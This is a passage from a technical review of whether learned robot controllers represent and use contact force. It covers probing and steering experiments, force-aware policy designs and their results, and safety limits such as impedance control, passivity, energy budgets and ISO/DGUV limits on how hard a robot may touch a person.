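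General-purpose chatbots estimate contact force poorly from images. The researchers showed four of them 16 frames from each contact in Hoi! and asked for the peak force. GPT-6 Astra was best at ranking the contacts by force (a correlation of 0.46), but its estimates were off by 11.2 N on average. Claude Fable 5.1 was off by 5.7 N on average, slightly better than the 6.7 N error from always guessing the typical peak, but its answers hardly distinguished strong pushes from weak ones.

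These experiments mostly tested how the models process images, so the complete robot controllers may encode more about force than the probes found. The researchers probed the parts of each VLA's state that describe the image, and only in OpenVLA did they also probe the parts that become the action. They gave the robot-trained world models video but no joint positions or actions, and they probed DreamZero before the stage that predicts its actions. A working controller often receives joint positions as well, and these also carry signs of the load.

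The study also does not establish how much of the variance in force can be recovered from video. The fine-tuned V-JEPA recovered 23% on RH20T, which is only a lower bound. Results for other physical quantities are more encouraging. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) tested video generators on simulated scenes, and its probes recovered gravity precisely, even though the encoded video given to the networks did not reveal it. One likely reason for the difference is that gravity changes how things move, while the pull on a jammed drawer may barely change the picture.

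### Predicting touch instead of only receiving it

A simulator removes some of this uncertainty because the experimenter sets the hidden variables. In *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) built PokeWorld, a simulated environment in which a finger pushes a round object around a flat arena. The object looks the same in every episode, but its mass, drag and contact stiffness differ.

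Each variable affects a different part of the episode. Drag determines how quickly a gliding object slows down:

v(t) = v(0) e^(−γt)

With γ at 0.5, the object keeps 78% of its speed after half a second, and with γ at 4 it keeps 14%. Mass determines how much a push changes the object's speed. Stiffness determines the height and duration of the peak in contact force, but has little effect on where the object goes. In PokeWorld, the force grows as the 3/2 power of the overlap between finger and object, so stiffness isn't in newtons per metre, although it plays the same role as the stiffness of a linear spring.

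The researchers trained small world models, with about five million parameters, on 4,000 episodes. Every model received images and the force commanded at the finger, and learned to predict its own numerical summary of later frames. Some also received touch readings and the finger's position and velocity, and some had to predict these readings. The table shows how well a linear probe recovered stiffness after training.

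| Sensor inputs | What the model had to predict besides its summary | R² for stiffness |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Nothing | −0.03 |
| Images, finger motion, touch | Nothing | −0.01 |
| Images | Finger motion | −0.01 |
| Images | Touch | 0.43 |
| Images | Finger motion and touch | 0.47 |
| Images, finger motion, touch | Finger motion and touch | 0.50 |

Receiving touch data made no difference by itself. The probe found no encoding of stiffness in a model that received the full touch signal, nor did a nonlinear probe. The inputs contained the information, because a separate network trained to estimate stiffness from them reached an R² of 0.78. But the probe recovered stiffness with an R² of 0.43 from a model that never received touch data and had to predict it.

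Tan and colleagues attribute this to the training objective. A network minimises squared error by predicting the average of what could happen next, given its internal state, so encoding a variable reduces the error only if the variable changes that average. Stiffness changes the peak of the touch signal but hardly changes the object's path, so a model that predicts only its own summary of the scene gains almost nothing by encoding stiffness.

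Another experiment supports this explanation. The researchers trained the full model with the error on touch weighted four times as heavily during contact as at other moments, and the probe's R² for stiffness was 0.49 in the run used for comparison. When they lowered this weight to 1, 0.25 and 0, R² fell to 0.31, 0.10 and 0.00.

The result with images alone would be useful because a manufacturer could put touch sensors on the training robots and leave them off the ones it sells. But that result is easier to get in PokeWorld than on most robots. PokeWorld's finger takes force commands, so the model can always compare the commanded push with what the images show, whereas most policies command a position.

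Results on real data were mixed. Tan and colleagues trained similar models on one robot from RH20T and tested them on new tasks. When a model received force as input and was also trained to predict it, a probe recovered the current force with an R² of 0.88. When it received force but wasn't trained to predict it, R² was −0.16. A model trained to predict force from images alone reached only −0.21, so the simulator result did not carry over to real data. Tristram and colleagues did get an improvement from images alone, but they started with a network of about a billion parameters already trained on video.

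An untrained network with random weights scored 0.91 when its inputs included force. A probe can find force in such a network because the sensor reading passes through it. The score of 0.88 therefore shows that training preserved the reading, not that it produced an understanding of force. Predicting force 0.4 seconds ahead is a better test. The model that received and predicted force scored 0.47 on this test, compared with 0.38 for the random network and 0.31 for assuming that force would stay constant.

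### When encoding and use come apart

To test whether their models used the hidden variables as well as encoding them, Tan and colleagues compared how much the prediction changes with a variable and how much the real outcome does:

S = (change in the forecast per unit of the variable) / (change in the true outcome per unit of the variable)

They estimated both slopes by regression, holding the starting situation and the other hidden variables fixed. Suppose an object glides for 0.8 seconds from a starting speed of 0.5. It travels 0.28 units with a drag of 1 and 0.20 with a drag of 2, so the extra drag shortens the glide by 0.08. S is 1 if the model's forecast also shortens by 0.08, and 0.5 if it shortens by 0.04. A model that ignores drag has an S of 0, and one that predicts longer glides with more drag has a negative S.

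A model could use drag in its forecasts even when a linear probe recovered drag poorly. In the model that received and predicted touch, the probe explained only 12% of the variance in drag during contact. It did better on pure glides but still fell well short of the near-perfect estimate possible from the images. Yet the glides this model forecast, though too short overall, shortened with increasing drag at almost exactly the right rate (S = 1.04).

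The researchers trained another version to predict quantities that depend directly on the hidden variables, such as the rate at which a gliding object loses speed. A probe then recovered drag almost perfectly on the same glides, but the model wrongly predicted that objects with more drag would glide further.

The result for mass was similar but less extreme. The extra training targets raised the R² for mass from 0.10 to 0.48. When the researchers compared the predicted effect of a push with the effect of no push, S rose only from 0.05 to 0.23, and the prediction error did not fall. Giving a model the true mass raised S to 0.56 but barely reduced the error.

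The prediction error came largely from how the models learned to turn their internal state into a forecast. The researchers froze the network trained with the extra targets and trained a new final stage to predict the difference that a push makes, instead of the summary of the future scene. The error fell from 0.34 to 0.19, on a scale where 1 is the error from predicting that the push has no effect. The new stage received no added information about mass, so the frozen network's internal state already held enough for a better prediction.

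This evidence doesn't fully support either view. The mechanism view is right that a quantity has to affect the output to matter, but one model got the physics backwards despite having a clean internal variable for drag. The outcome view is supported by the model whose glides followed drag although a probe could barely find it, but that model may still have represented drag in a form that a linear probe misses. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) found that video encoders spread physical variables across the network rather than storing them separately, as a physics engine does.

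The slope ratio S is measured by varying the drag in the world, not the network's representation of drag, so an S of 1 doesn't identify which part of the internal state produced the forecast. The ratio also measures only predictions, and a controller could forecast accurately without using the forecast to choose its push.

### A policy that balances a ball

Pan, Coros and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, probed a policy that chose the actions of a four-fingered robot hand. The hand held up a small plate and had to keep a ball from rolling off. The policy had no camera. It received the actual and commanded joint angles and, from touch sensors, the strength and location of each contact. It learned by reinforcement learning in simulation. Its memory, a set of 256 numbers, carried information from one moment to the next.

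A linear probe recovered the ball's position from this memory with an R² of 0.76 in one direction and 0.62 in the other. For velocity, the scores were 0.23 and 0.15. Such low velocity scores are odd for a balancing task, since a ball rolling towards the edge needs a different response from one rolling back to the centre. Pan and colleagues suggest that the policy encodes motion less precisely because its contact signals are noisy. Given the PokeWorld results, though, a low linear probe score is poor evidence that the policy's actions ignore velocity.

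The researchers then ran the policy with balls of 50, 150 and 250 g, 100 times each, and plotted the two directions in which its memory varied most. Over five seconds, the memory states separated into three groups, one for each mass. They had not trained the policy to report mass, although a second network that scored its actions during training received the true state of the ball.

With the 50 g plate, the lightest ball puts a load of about 1 N on the fingers and the heaviest about 3 N. The touch sensors measure most of that difference directly, so even a memory with random weights might separate the balls by mass. However, the groups became clearer over time, which suggests that the policy's memory combined many readings instead of passing on the latest one. Pan and colleagues did not change the memory to see whether the fingers would respond, so their evidence doesn't show whether the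 policy uses the information it encodes to control the fingers.

Older work came close to such a test. OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) described a policy trained in simulations with constantly changing physics. Its developers used probes to read properties such as the cube's size from the policy's memory. When they erased the memory mid-run, the policy turned the cube more slowly for a while and then recovered. This showed that the policy used its memory, but erasing everything can't show which stored quantity mattered.

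The world model in *RoboPack* (2024) was designed to estimate a set of hidden, unlabelled physical properties for each object from a history of sight and touch. It passed these estimates to a network that predicted what a push would do, and a planner used the predictions to choose actions. The hidden properties can therefore influence the robot's actions, though the prediction network could still learn to give them little weight.

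### Changing the force inside the network

One way to test whether a policy uses force is to remove the force signal. *Demystifying When and Why VLAs Fail in Contact-Rich Tasks* (2026) retrained several VLAs with random noise in place of their force readings. The network size and number of inputs stayed the same, so any loss of performance had to come from the missing information. ForceVLA's success rate at inserting a key fell from 42.5% to 15.0%. TA-VLA's success rate did not change significantly at inserting a key or pressing a button.

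ForceVLA evidently benefited from the force signal on that task. The TA-VLA result is harder to interpret because the original policy may never have used force, or the retrained version may have learned to rely on vision instead. The experiment compares two policies with different training, so it can't show what a single policy does with a force it has encoded.

That requires intervening on the internal state while the policy is running. Such experiments on robot policies began to appear in 2025. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) selected individual units in VLAs such as OpenVLA and set them to a fixed value, which changed the robot's behaviour without retraining. *RoboIRS* (2026) adds a chosen vector to the internal state between two layers, and cites several other studies that steer policies through their internal features.

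*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) uses a stricter method. The experimenter runs a policy on two inputs, copies part of the internal state from one run into the other, and checks whether the robot's target changes as a causal model predicts. Copying the part that represents the noun in the instruction should make the robot reach for the other object, wherever it is. Copying the part that represents the image can change where the policy locates the original object. In *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026), editing an average of 2.3 internal features made a policy choose the other object in every trial and complete the task in 93.3% of trials.

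These interventions changed which object a robot reached for or where it reached, but not how hard it pushed. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) alters representations of physics, but in a video encoder that doesn't control a robot. The same methods could be applied to force, and the pry bar example shows what the result should look like.

Suppose a policy has made a light test push against a load, and a probe can decode the load's stiffness at the hand, 250 N/m, from the policy's internal state. As before, a 30 N push needs a target 150 mm from the starting point, because the load gives way by 120 mm and the remaining 30 mm gap between hand and target produces the force. The experimenter then overwrites the encoded stiffness with 2,500 N/m without changing the real load. A load that stiff would give way by only 12 mm, so a policy that uses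 the encoded value should output a target of 42 mm. The hand would then push the real, softer load with 8.4 N. A policy that encodes stiffness but doesn't use it would still push with 30 N.

A clear drop in the push would be good evidence that the policy uses the encoded stiffness, but no change would prove little. A probe finds the direction that best predicts stiffness, and the policy's later layers may use a different one. Copying the state from a run with a stiff load avoids this problem because the network produced that state itself. The policy may also correct the false value as soon as new sensor readings arrive, so the experimenter has to repeat the edit at every step. A large enough disturbance almost anywhere in a network can weaken a push, so the experimenter should also try random changes of the same size, which should not produce the 42 mm target.

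## What changes when a controller senses or predicts force

Editing a trained policy's internal state can show whether it uses force. Engineers can also study the role of force by building it into a controller and comparing that controller with a similar one that lacks it. Several groups did this in 2026. Some designs take force as an input, others require the policy to predict or command it, and one uses it only during training.

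Three earlier VLAs often serve as baselines. π0 outputs motions and receives no force readings. ForceVLA adds force readings and learns how to divide the work between several small specialised networks. TA-VLA receives recent force readings and is also trained to predict future ones.

### Force as an input

The simplest design feeds wrist-sensor readings into the policy alongside the images. But far more of a VLA's input comes from images than from a force sensor, so the trained network can easily end up making little use of the force readings. Giving force too much weight is also harmful. When Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *FAVLA*, fixed the weight of force at one half throughout a gear-assembly task, success fell from 90% to zero. With large fixed weights, the gripper sometimes let go before the gear had touched anything.

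*FR-VLA* (2026) describes a policy that learns when force matters. Before training, software labels each moment of the demonstrations as free motion or contact, with a separate approach phase for some tasks. It marks the start of contact when the measured force differs from its recent baseline by at least 5 N for 0.3 seconds. The policy then learns to recognise these phases from the images and the instruction, without the force readings. It uses its estimate of the phase to calculate a number g, which is positive when force should count for more and negative when it should count for less. If the policy is unsure of the phase, g moves closer to zero.

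The part of the network that chooses the action divides its attention among its inputs, in shares that add up to 100%. Adding g to the force inputs' score multiplies their weight relative to the other inputs by e^g. If force normally gets 5% of the attention, a g of 2 raises its share to 28%, and a g of −2 cuts it to 0.7%.

The developers tested this policy on two arms, a UR5e and a UR3e, with 20 trials at each of six stages in five tasks, including gear assembly, screw tightening and buckling a seat belt. It succeeded in 58.3% of trials on average, while the best of four comparison policies reached 37.5%. When the developers removed the gate but kept the force readings, success fell to 35.0%. With a cruder gate that opened whenever the measured force was large, the policy assembled 14 of 20 gears, compared with 18 for the full version.

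One recorded run shows why the cruder gate does worse. A cable plug jammed twice, and each time the policy pulled back and tried again. During each retreat the force dropped to nearly nothing, which meant that the jam had cleared, and the learned gate stayed open to let that information through. On a different task, wiping a curved surface, the policy gave force less attention throughout the steady contact. This is reasonable for completing the task, since a steady reading adds little to the choice of the next movement, but it is a safety concern because pressure can build up slowly during a long wipe.

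FAVLA instead varies how often the policy consults the sensor. A large, slow network processes the images, the instruction and the recent force readings, and predicts how much the force will vary over the next 32 actions. A smaller network revises those actions with the latest readings, n times in each cycle:

n = max(1, ⌈4v⌉)

Here v is the predicted variation, from 0 to 1, and the brackets mean rounding up. With v at 0.1 the small network runs once per cycle, and with v at 0.6 it runs three times. The policy revises its actions 25.8 times a second at the highest setting and 13.5 times at the lowest.

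More frequent revision leaves less time for force to build up unnoticed. Suppose a rigid obstacle stops the tool while the policy's target keeps advancing at 50 mm a second, with a low-level stiffness of 1,000 N/m as before. The contact force then grows by 50 N every second, so it rises by 3.7 N between revisions at the slow rate and 1.9 N at the fast rate.

Li, Tang and colleagues tested FAVLA on a seven-jointed xArm, which inserted USB plugs, assembled gears, flipped cardboard boxes, wiped a board and peeled cucumbers. Over 20 to 30 trials per task, FAVLA's average success rate was 88.8%, compared with 69.6% for ForceVLA and 43.1% for π0.

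### Force as a forecast

A force reading alone isn't enough to determine whether anything is wrong. If an eraser presses on a board with 3 N, that could be right or far too little, depending on what the robot is supposed to be doing. A controller that also forecasts the force can compare the reading with the forecast.

He, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *FAWAM*, built a controller around this comparison. About once a second it outputs a series of movements together with the wrench it expects to measure while carrying them out. Ten times a second, a second and much smaller network receives the difference:

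e = w(measured) − w(predicted)

If the forecast was 8 N and the sensor reads 3 N because the board has tilted away, the gap is −5 N and the small network can push the eraser further forward. The network also outputs a score for whether a correction is needed, and the robot applies one only if the score exceeds 0.8. To train this network, the researchers let the policy run, took over through a force-feedback arm whenever the contact went wrong, and recorded their corrections in 20 episodes per task.

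The robot was a Franka arm, and its four tasks were erasing a whiteboard, peeling a cucumber, pivoting a box and wiping a vase, with 20 trials each. He and colleagues report that FAWAM succeeded in 85.00% of trials, which is 36.25 percentage points higher than the best policy without force (48.75%) and 21.25 points higher than the best existing force-aware policy (63.75%).

The second comparison overstates FAWAM's advantage, because FAWAM had learned from human corrections and the other controllers had not. When He and colleagues also gave TA-VLA a correcting network and the same number of human corrections, it succeeded in 61 of 80 trials (76.25%), against FAWAM's 68 of 80 (85%). Chance alone could easily produce that 8.75-point gap.

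The correcting network helped most when something changed during a run. The researchers tilted the board while the robot was erasing, raised or lowered the cucumber, and disturbed two other tasks in similar ways. The policy succeeded in 16 of 20 such trials with the correcting network and in 3 of 20 without it. It forecast the wrench in both cases but acted on a mismatch only with the correcting network.

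A forecast of force can also be too detailed, because sensors are noisy and a network that has to predict every reading may use its capacity to model the noise. *ForceLDM* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training two policies side by side, a teacher and a student. For each recorded demonstration, the teacher receives the force readings over the next 32 steps and the way the image will move, and it learns which parts of this information help it output the demonstrated action. Only the student runs on the robot, and it receives just the current observations. It is trained to output the same action and to reproduce some of the teacher's internal state, so it learns to anticipate the parts of the future that helped the teacher.

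The student succeeded in 87.1% of trials on five xArm tasks, four of which were also in FAVLA's tests. A smaller comparison used three tasks, two of which the researchers repeated under changed conditions. There, the student scored 85.1%, while a version that predicted the future signals directly scored 62.1%.

### Force as a command

The policies discussed so far output only movements. The policy in *ForceVLA2* (Li, Zhaxizhuoma and colleagues, 2026) outputs a change in the gripper's pose and six numbers for the force and torque the gripper should exert. This is a learned version of hybrid position/force control, a 1981 engineering method that regulates position in some directions and force in the others. A robot wiping a board, for example, would control its position along the surface and how hard it presses. The ForceVLA2 policy also estimates its progress through the current step of the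 task and moves to the next step when the estimate passes a threshold.

A policy that commands force at the hand doesn't need an estimate of the load's stiffness. In the pry bar example, a given push at the hand produces the same force at the tip however stiff the load is. The policy still needs the position of the fulcrum.

A force command also differs from a position command when the load gives way, because it has no end point. In the earlier example, the spring's push fades over the remaining 30 mm to the commanded position. Under a 30 N force command, if the arm responds like a free 2 kg mass, it accelerates at 15 m/s², travels 75 mm in the first tenth of a second, and keeps speeding up until the command changes or damping balances the push.

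Li, Zhaxizhuoma and colleagues collected 1,000 demonstrations of five tasks, including wiping, pressing and assembling. They report success rates 48.0% and 35.0% higher than those of π0 and its successor π0.5, and fewer failures from overloading the arm.

A controller needs an estimate of which way the surface faces to split its commands between force and position. *FR-VLA* describes Force Policy, another system from 2026, in which a local controller infers this direction from force feedback. The controller estimates a set of axes that fit the contact, and regulates force along some of them and motion along the rest. Of the designs described here, this one comes closest to the mechanism view, because the direction of contact is an explicit quantity that an engineer could read out and check.

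### Learning from force and then removing the sensor

Force sensors are expensive and fragile, so Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FD-VLA*, do without one on the finished robot. They train a module to guess an encoding of the force reading from the camera images and the robot's own state. During training the real sensor supplies the right answer:

L = ‖f(predicted) − f(measured)‖²

Afterwards, the policy runs on the estimated force alone. Zhao, Wang and colleagues tried this on a UR5e arm that cleaned a whiteboard, pressed an emergency button and put a plug in a socket. They were surprised that the policy did better with the estimated force than with the real readings.

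The module calculates its guess from the images and the robot's state, so the guess can't contain more information about force than they do, and the advantage must have come from something else. Zhao, Wang and colleagues point to noise and slow drift in the raw readings, which the module smooths out. They also think the module combines force, vision and the robot's state in a form that the rest of the network can use more easily.

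This result is more encouraging for success than for safety, because the module can't distinguish between different forces when the images and the robot's state are the same. The probes of Tristram and colleagues had similar trouble with strong pushes that caused little movement. Zhao, Wang and colleagues name joint torque among the signals that reflect contact force, but a robot that measures joint torque still has a kind of force sensor.

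### Whether prediction adds anything to sensing

On the outcome view, giving a policy force readings and plenty of demonstrations might be enough, while the mechanism view suggests that training it to predict force should help further. Such training pushes the network to encode what the force depends on, as it did with stiffness in the simulations by Tan and colleagues.

Two of the papers compare a policy that does not use force data, one that takes force as an input, and one that also predicts force. The table gives their average success rates.

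| Test | No force | Force as input | Input and prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, four tasks, 80 trials | 48.75% | 56.25% | 73.75% |
| Tang and colleagues, five tasks, 115 trials | 41.1% | 58.5% | 67.7% |
| The same policies under changed conditions, 90 trials | 18.9% | 36.7% | 34.5% |
| Tang and colleagues, a second robot, 40 trials | 20.0% | 17.5% | 62.5% |

He et al. ran the cleanest of these tests because they added one element at a time to the same base policy. If their trials were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the gain from predicting force is about 3 to 32 percentage points. The interval for the gain from force input alone is about −8 to 23 points, so that gain may not be real. Half of the extra successes from prediction came from one task, pivoting the box, where successes rose from 9 to 16 out of 20.

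Tang and colleagues compared TA-VLA, a policy that receives and predicts force, with two other policies. On their second robot, an arm called Piper-X that estimates joint torque from motor currents, adding the torque readings did not help, and TA-VLA did far better than both of the other policies. They don't state whether TA-VLA used the same base model on this arm, so prediction may not explain all of the difference.

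On familiar tasks, prediction usually improves success more than the table's first step does. Under changed conditions, that advantage disappears. The most relevant change replaced the wooden box in the flipping task with a 3D-printed one, which had different friction. The policy without force and the policy with force as an input each flipped it in 4 of 15 trials. TA-VLA succeeded in 2 and the ForceLDM student in 12. A policy that received force but predicted future images instead succeeded in 11. Predicting images therefore worked nearly as well as predicting force and motion together, although the new box also looked different, and 15 trials is a small sample.

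Another comparison suggests that force isn't special as a prediction target. Tang and colleagues trained versions of ForceLDM whose teacher received only future force or only future image motion. Across three tasks, anticipating force gave 68.0% success, anticipating motion gave 70.7%, and anticipating both gave 90.7%. Force was the better target for flipping a box (90% against 60%), where the robot must maintain pressure, and motion was better for inserting a VGA plug (60% against 30%), where alignment is harder. A defender of the outcome view can say that a policy benefits from anticipating whatever its actions will change, including force. A defender of the mechanism view can reply that success was 20 points lower when the policy anticipated motion without force.

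It is also unclear how prediction helps. In FAWAM, the small network compares the forecast with the sensor reading while the robot is working. TA-VLA makes no such comparison, so its training to predict must help by shaping the network. That would fit the earlier test in which TA-VLA did not get significantly worse when retrained with noise in place of its force readings. A policy may benefit from having learned about force while making little use of its force readings.

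These ablations (runs with one part removed or added) leave out two tests needed to resolve the dispute. The first would train a policy on the same data as the others to predict force without receiving it, which would separate the benefit of the sensor from that of the training. FAVLA's ablation instead lacks a version that receives force without predicting it. The second would change a single hidden variable while the scene looks the same, for example by making a lid ten times stiffer. Changes of colour, height or camera angle mostly test vision.

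The research groups also chose their own tasks, collected their own demonstrations and trained the competing systems themselves. These choices matter, because ForceVLA and TA-VLA rank differently in different papers. ForceVLA beats TA-VLA in the FAVLA paper. But TA-VLA leads by 67.7% to 50.7% in the ForceLDM paper, which has several authors, the type of arm and four tasks in common with the FAVLA paper. The two systems tie in the FAWAM paper. With only 20 trials per task, the success rates are also imprecise. A policy that succeeds 15 times could have a true success rate anywhere from about 53% to 89%.

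### Higher success with higher force

Most of the evidence above concerns whether the robot finished the task. FAWAM and FR-VLA report no peak forces. ForceLDM counts a trial as a failure if the contact force reaches 25 N, so its success rate accounts for this limit, but the paper doesn't separate these failures from failed insertions. ForceVLA2 reports arm overloads, which indicate a risk of damage to the robot more than to whatever it touches.

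Li, Tang and colleagues measured peak force at the gripper in two tasks, which they chose because gears and cardboard boxes break easily. The table gives the peak force averaged across trials.

| Policy | Gear assembly | Box flipping |
|---|---|---|
| π0, without force | 12.5 N | 12.8 N |
| TA-VLA with force as an input only | 13.0 N | 13.9 N |
| TA-VLA with input and prediction | 13.5 N | 11.0 N |
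| ForceVLA | 10.9 N | 12.6 N |
| FAVLA | 7.6 N | 10.9 N |

The version of TA-VLA that received force as an input but did not predict it applied a slightly higher peak force than π0 on both tasks. Adding prediction raised the peak force further on the gear task and lowered it on the box task. So a policy can sense and even predict force without becoming gentler.

Higher success also came with higher force in three of FAVLA's comparisons. When Li, Tang and colleagues added force prediction to a policy that used only vision, its success with gears rose from 63.3% to 70.0% and its average peak force rose from 12.5 N to 13.6 N. The last component they added raised success at flipping boxes from 80% to 95% and peak force from 10.1 N to 10.9 N. With an unfamiliar workpiece that had less friction, FAVLA succeeded more often than TA-VLA (50% against 40%) and pressed harder (15.2 N against 14.6 N).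 These differences are small, and the paper doesn't report how much the peaks varied between trials.

Some of the extra force may have been necessary. To hold an object by friction against a sideways load of 5 N, a robot has to press with 5/μ newtons, where μ is the coefficient of friction. That is 10 N if μ is 0.5 and 16.7 N if μ is 0.3. A success rate can't show whether the object can safely bear 16.7 N, and Li, Tang and colleagues don't report how many gears or boxes broke.

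FAVLA also provides the best evidence here that predicting force can reduce it. It compares its scheduler, which revises the actions more often when it predicts that the force will vary, with one that reacts to variation the sensor has already recorded. The two schedulers revised the actions about equally often and had the same success rates. Peak force was lower with the forecast, at 7.6 N rather than 8.6 N for gears and 10.9 N rather than 11.8 N for boxes. This is consistent with the mechanism view, since a forecast lets the policy prepare for a contact before it happens.

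But the largest reduction in peak force, from 12.0 N to 7.6 N in gear assembly, came when the researchers added the component that adjusts the balance between force and vision. They attribute the drop to better aim, because the loose gear knocked against its base less often. A robot can evidently apply less force by seeing more accurately where to go, without modeling force any better.

An average of peak forces is a weak guide to safety. Ten trials that each peak at 7.6 N have the same average as nine that peak at 6 N and one that peaks at 22 N, and the 22 N peak breaks the gear. The averages may also exclude failed trials. Li, Tang and colleagues describe an average over all trials, but in one table they leave the force blank wherever no trial succeeded, which implies that they counted only successful trials. If so, a policy that failed by ramming the gear into its base would not have a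 higher average as a result.

Filtering can flatten the peaks in a sensor's signal before the policy receives it. To suppress noise, He et al. filter out anything much faster than 10 cycles a second from their readings. This also flattens short impacts, so a knock that lasts a hundredth of a second reaches the network at less than half its true height.

The time between sensor readings sets another limit. ForceLDM carries out all 32 planned actions before it reads the sensor again. If it runs them at the demonstrations' speed of 30 a second, that takes just over a second. In the earlier example, where the target advances at 50 mm a second against a rigid obstacle, the force would grow by 53 N in that time, more than twice the 25 N at which ForceLDM's developers count a trial as a failure.

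## Limiting force outside the learned controller

A learned policy can sense and predict force and still press harder than one that does neither, so many engineers prefer not to rely on the policy for safety. They put a simpler system between it and the motors to limit the force, speed or energy of its commands. This approach is compatible with both the mechanism view and the outcome view, because if the limits hold for every possible command, nobody needs to know what the policy represents.

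### Choosing how the arm gives way

The simpler program is often an impedance controller. As Hogan argued in *Impedance Control* in 1985, a robot and the object it handles form one mechanical system, so an engineer can't treat the arm in isolation. Controlling position alone is inadequate, and so is controlling force alone. The controller also has to govern how the arm moves in response to a force. Impedance control does this with the spring-and-damper rule given earlier, plus a term for the hand's apparent mass:

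M a + D v + K (x − x₀) = F

F is the force from the object, x the hand's position, v its velocity and a its acceleration. The policy supplies the target position x₀, and the engineer chooses the apparent mass M, damping D and stiffness K.

The equation doesn't limit the force by itself. With K at 1,000 N/m, a policy that sets its target a metre inside a wall commands 1,000 N. The engineer therefore adds hard limits. For example, if a target is more than 30 mm from the hand, a few lines of code can move it back to 30 mm, which caps the steady push at 30 N. The cap holds even if the policy keeps moving its target further into an obstacle. A speed limit is still necessary, because in a collision the moving arm's inertia adds to the push of the spring. A power limit caps force times speed, which is 7.5 watts for an arm that pushes with 30 N at 0.25 m/s.

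Such a limit protects people only if it is reliable. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from Germany's accident insurers, requires these safety functions to reach "category 3" and "performance level d" in a standard for machine controls. This means, roughly, that no single fault may disable the function and that dangerous failures must occur less than once in a million hours. According to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy, the 2025 edition of the main robot standard usually accepts the lower performance level b for very weak robots that pose no significant hazard.

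The guide also bars testers who measure how hard a robot hits or squeezes from counting any limit on force or speed that isn't a safety function. They must switch the limit off or assume the worst case. Gentleness that a policy has learned therefore doesn't count in the test, even if its network represents force perfectly.

### Contact with unknown objects

Contact can also make a robot unstable, so that it shakes harder and harder. Hogan, in *Interaction Stability*, a set of lecture slides, gives the example of a position controller that accumulates its error over time. It can be stable on its own and become unstable when it takes hold of more mass. The accumulating controller from the discussion of the internal model principle has this weakness. With its settings, it is stable only if

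m < Kp Kd / Ki = 1,000 × 80 / 5,000 = 16 kg

The 2 kg mass in that example is well below the limit. If the same controller picked up a 20 kg crate, its oscillations would grow until something else stopped them. To prevent this by adjusting the settings, an engineer would need to know how heavy the crate might be.

Hogan's remedy is to make the robot behave like a passive physical system, one that can't give out more energy than it has stored or received. If F v is the power flowing from the robot into the object, and E₀ is the energy the robot holds at the start, passivity means that at every later time

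∫ F v dt ≤ E₀

Masses, springs and dampers are all passive, meaning they can't create energy. In 1988 Edward Colgate and Hogan proved that a robot that is passive at the point of contact remains stable against any passive object. This is because any energy that leaves one enters the other, and neither can create energy, so the total can't grow, which a growing oscillation would require.

The proof requires no information about the object's mass, stiffness or shape, so neither the controller nor the engineer needs a model of the object to ensure stability. This supports the view that safe contact does not require such a model, though passivity is a strict requirement and can make a robot slower and less precise.

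The guarantee applies to an impedance controller with a fixed target. A learned policy keeps moving the target, and each move can put energy into the virtual spring. Moving the target 30 mm past a stationary hand adds 0.45 J. A policy that did this ten times a second could feed up to 4.5 watts into whatever the arm was touching.

Engineers deal with this by giving the policy an energy budget, usually called an energy tank. A program subtracts the energy that the policy's commands inject and may add back energy that the damping absorbs. It blocks or shrinks any command that would inject more than remains. Suppose the budget starts at 1 J, nothing is added back, and the hand reaches its target after each move. The policy can then make two 30 mm moves, which leave 0.1 J, enough for a third move of only 14 mm.

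The object also has to be passive. People are not, because they add energy when they push back on the arm. A conveyor belt or a second robot also adds energy.

### Stable but too strong

Passivity limits energy, but objects break and fingers bruise because of force or pressure. The pry bar described earlier is passive, since an ideal lever does as much work at its tip as it receives at its handle. A passive robot can therefore remain stable while using the bar to turn a 30 N push into 600 N.

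One advantage of an energy budget over a force limit is that it doesn't depend on the lever ratio. If the robot may put 1.8 J into the handle, its work can deliver at most 1.8 J to the load, wherever the fulcrum is. But the force this energy produces grows with the square root of the contact's stiffness. In the original example, 1.8 J produces 600 N, but it would produce 190 N if the contact were ten times softer and about 1,900 N if it were ten times stiffer. Pressure also depends on the area of the tip. If the bar ends in an edge 20 mm long and 1 mm wide (0.2 cm²), 600 N produces 3,000 N/cm². Whoever sets the budget needs to know the stiffness and the area, or assume the worst values for both.

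### How hard a robot may touch a person

In 2016, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. One method it permits is power and force limiting, in which the robot may touch somebody, on purpose or by accident, as long as the force and pressure stay below limits for each part of the body. ISO 10218:2025, the main standard for industrial robots, now incorporates the specification and its limits, according to SICK's *More safety for humans and machines*.

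ISO distinguishes quasi-static contact, where the robot can trap a body part against something, from transient contact, where the body part can recoil. DGUV's guide contains the limits that ISO adopted in 2016. These are some of them:

| Body part | Force when trapped | Pressure when trapped | Allowance for a brief impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 110 N/cm² | None |
| Skull and forehead | 130 N | 110–130 N/cm² | None |
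| Chest | 140 N | 120–170 N/cm² | Twice the values for trapping |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 190–300 N/cm² | Twice the values for trapping |
| Thighs and knees | 220 N | 220–250 N/cm² | Twice the values for trapping |

The pressure limits come from an experiment that measured the pressure at which 100 people began to feel pain. DGUV set the limits at the third quartile of the results, so about three quarters of the participants felt pain at or below them. The force limits come from a review of 180 publications and are meant to prevent even minor injuries. The guide calls for layouts that keep the robot away from people's heads, and *Safe physical HRI* (2019) describes a robot programmed to stop when it came near a person's head.

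A robot has to respect both the force limit and the pressure limit, and the contact area determines which is stricter. DGUV (2019) describes a curve on which the permissible force first rises in proportion to the area. For the breastbone, with limits of 140 N and 120 N/cm², pressure is the stricter limit when the contact area is below about 1.2 cm², as it is for the tips of most tools.

For testing, DGUV recommends sampling the force at least 1,000 times a second and filtering out only changes faster than about 100 cycles a second. An official test could therefore record a sharp knock that FAWAM, whose filter is set at 10 cycles a second, would hardly register.

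### One collision, worked through

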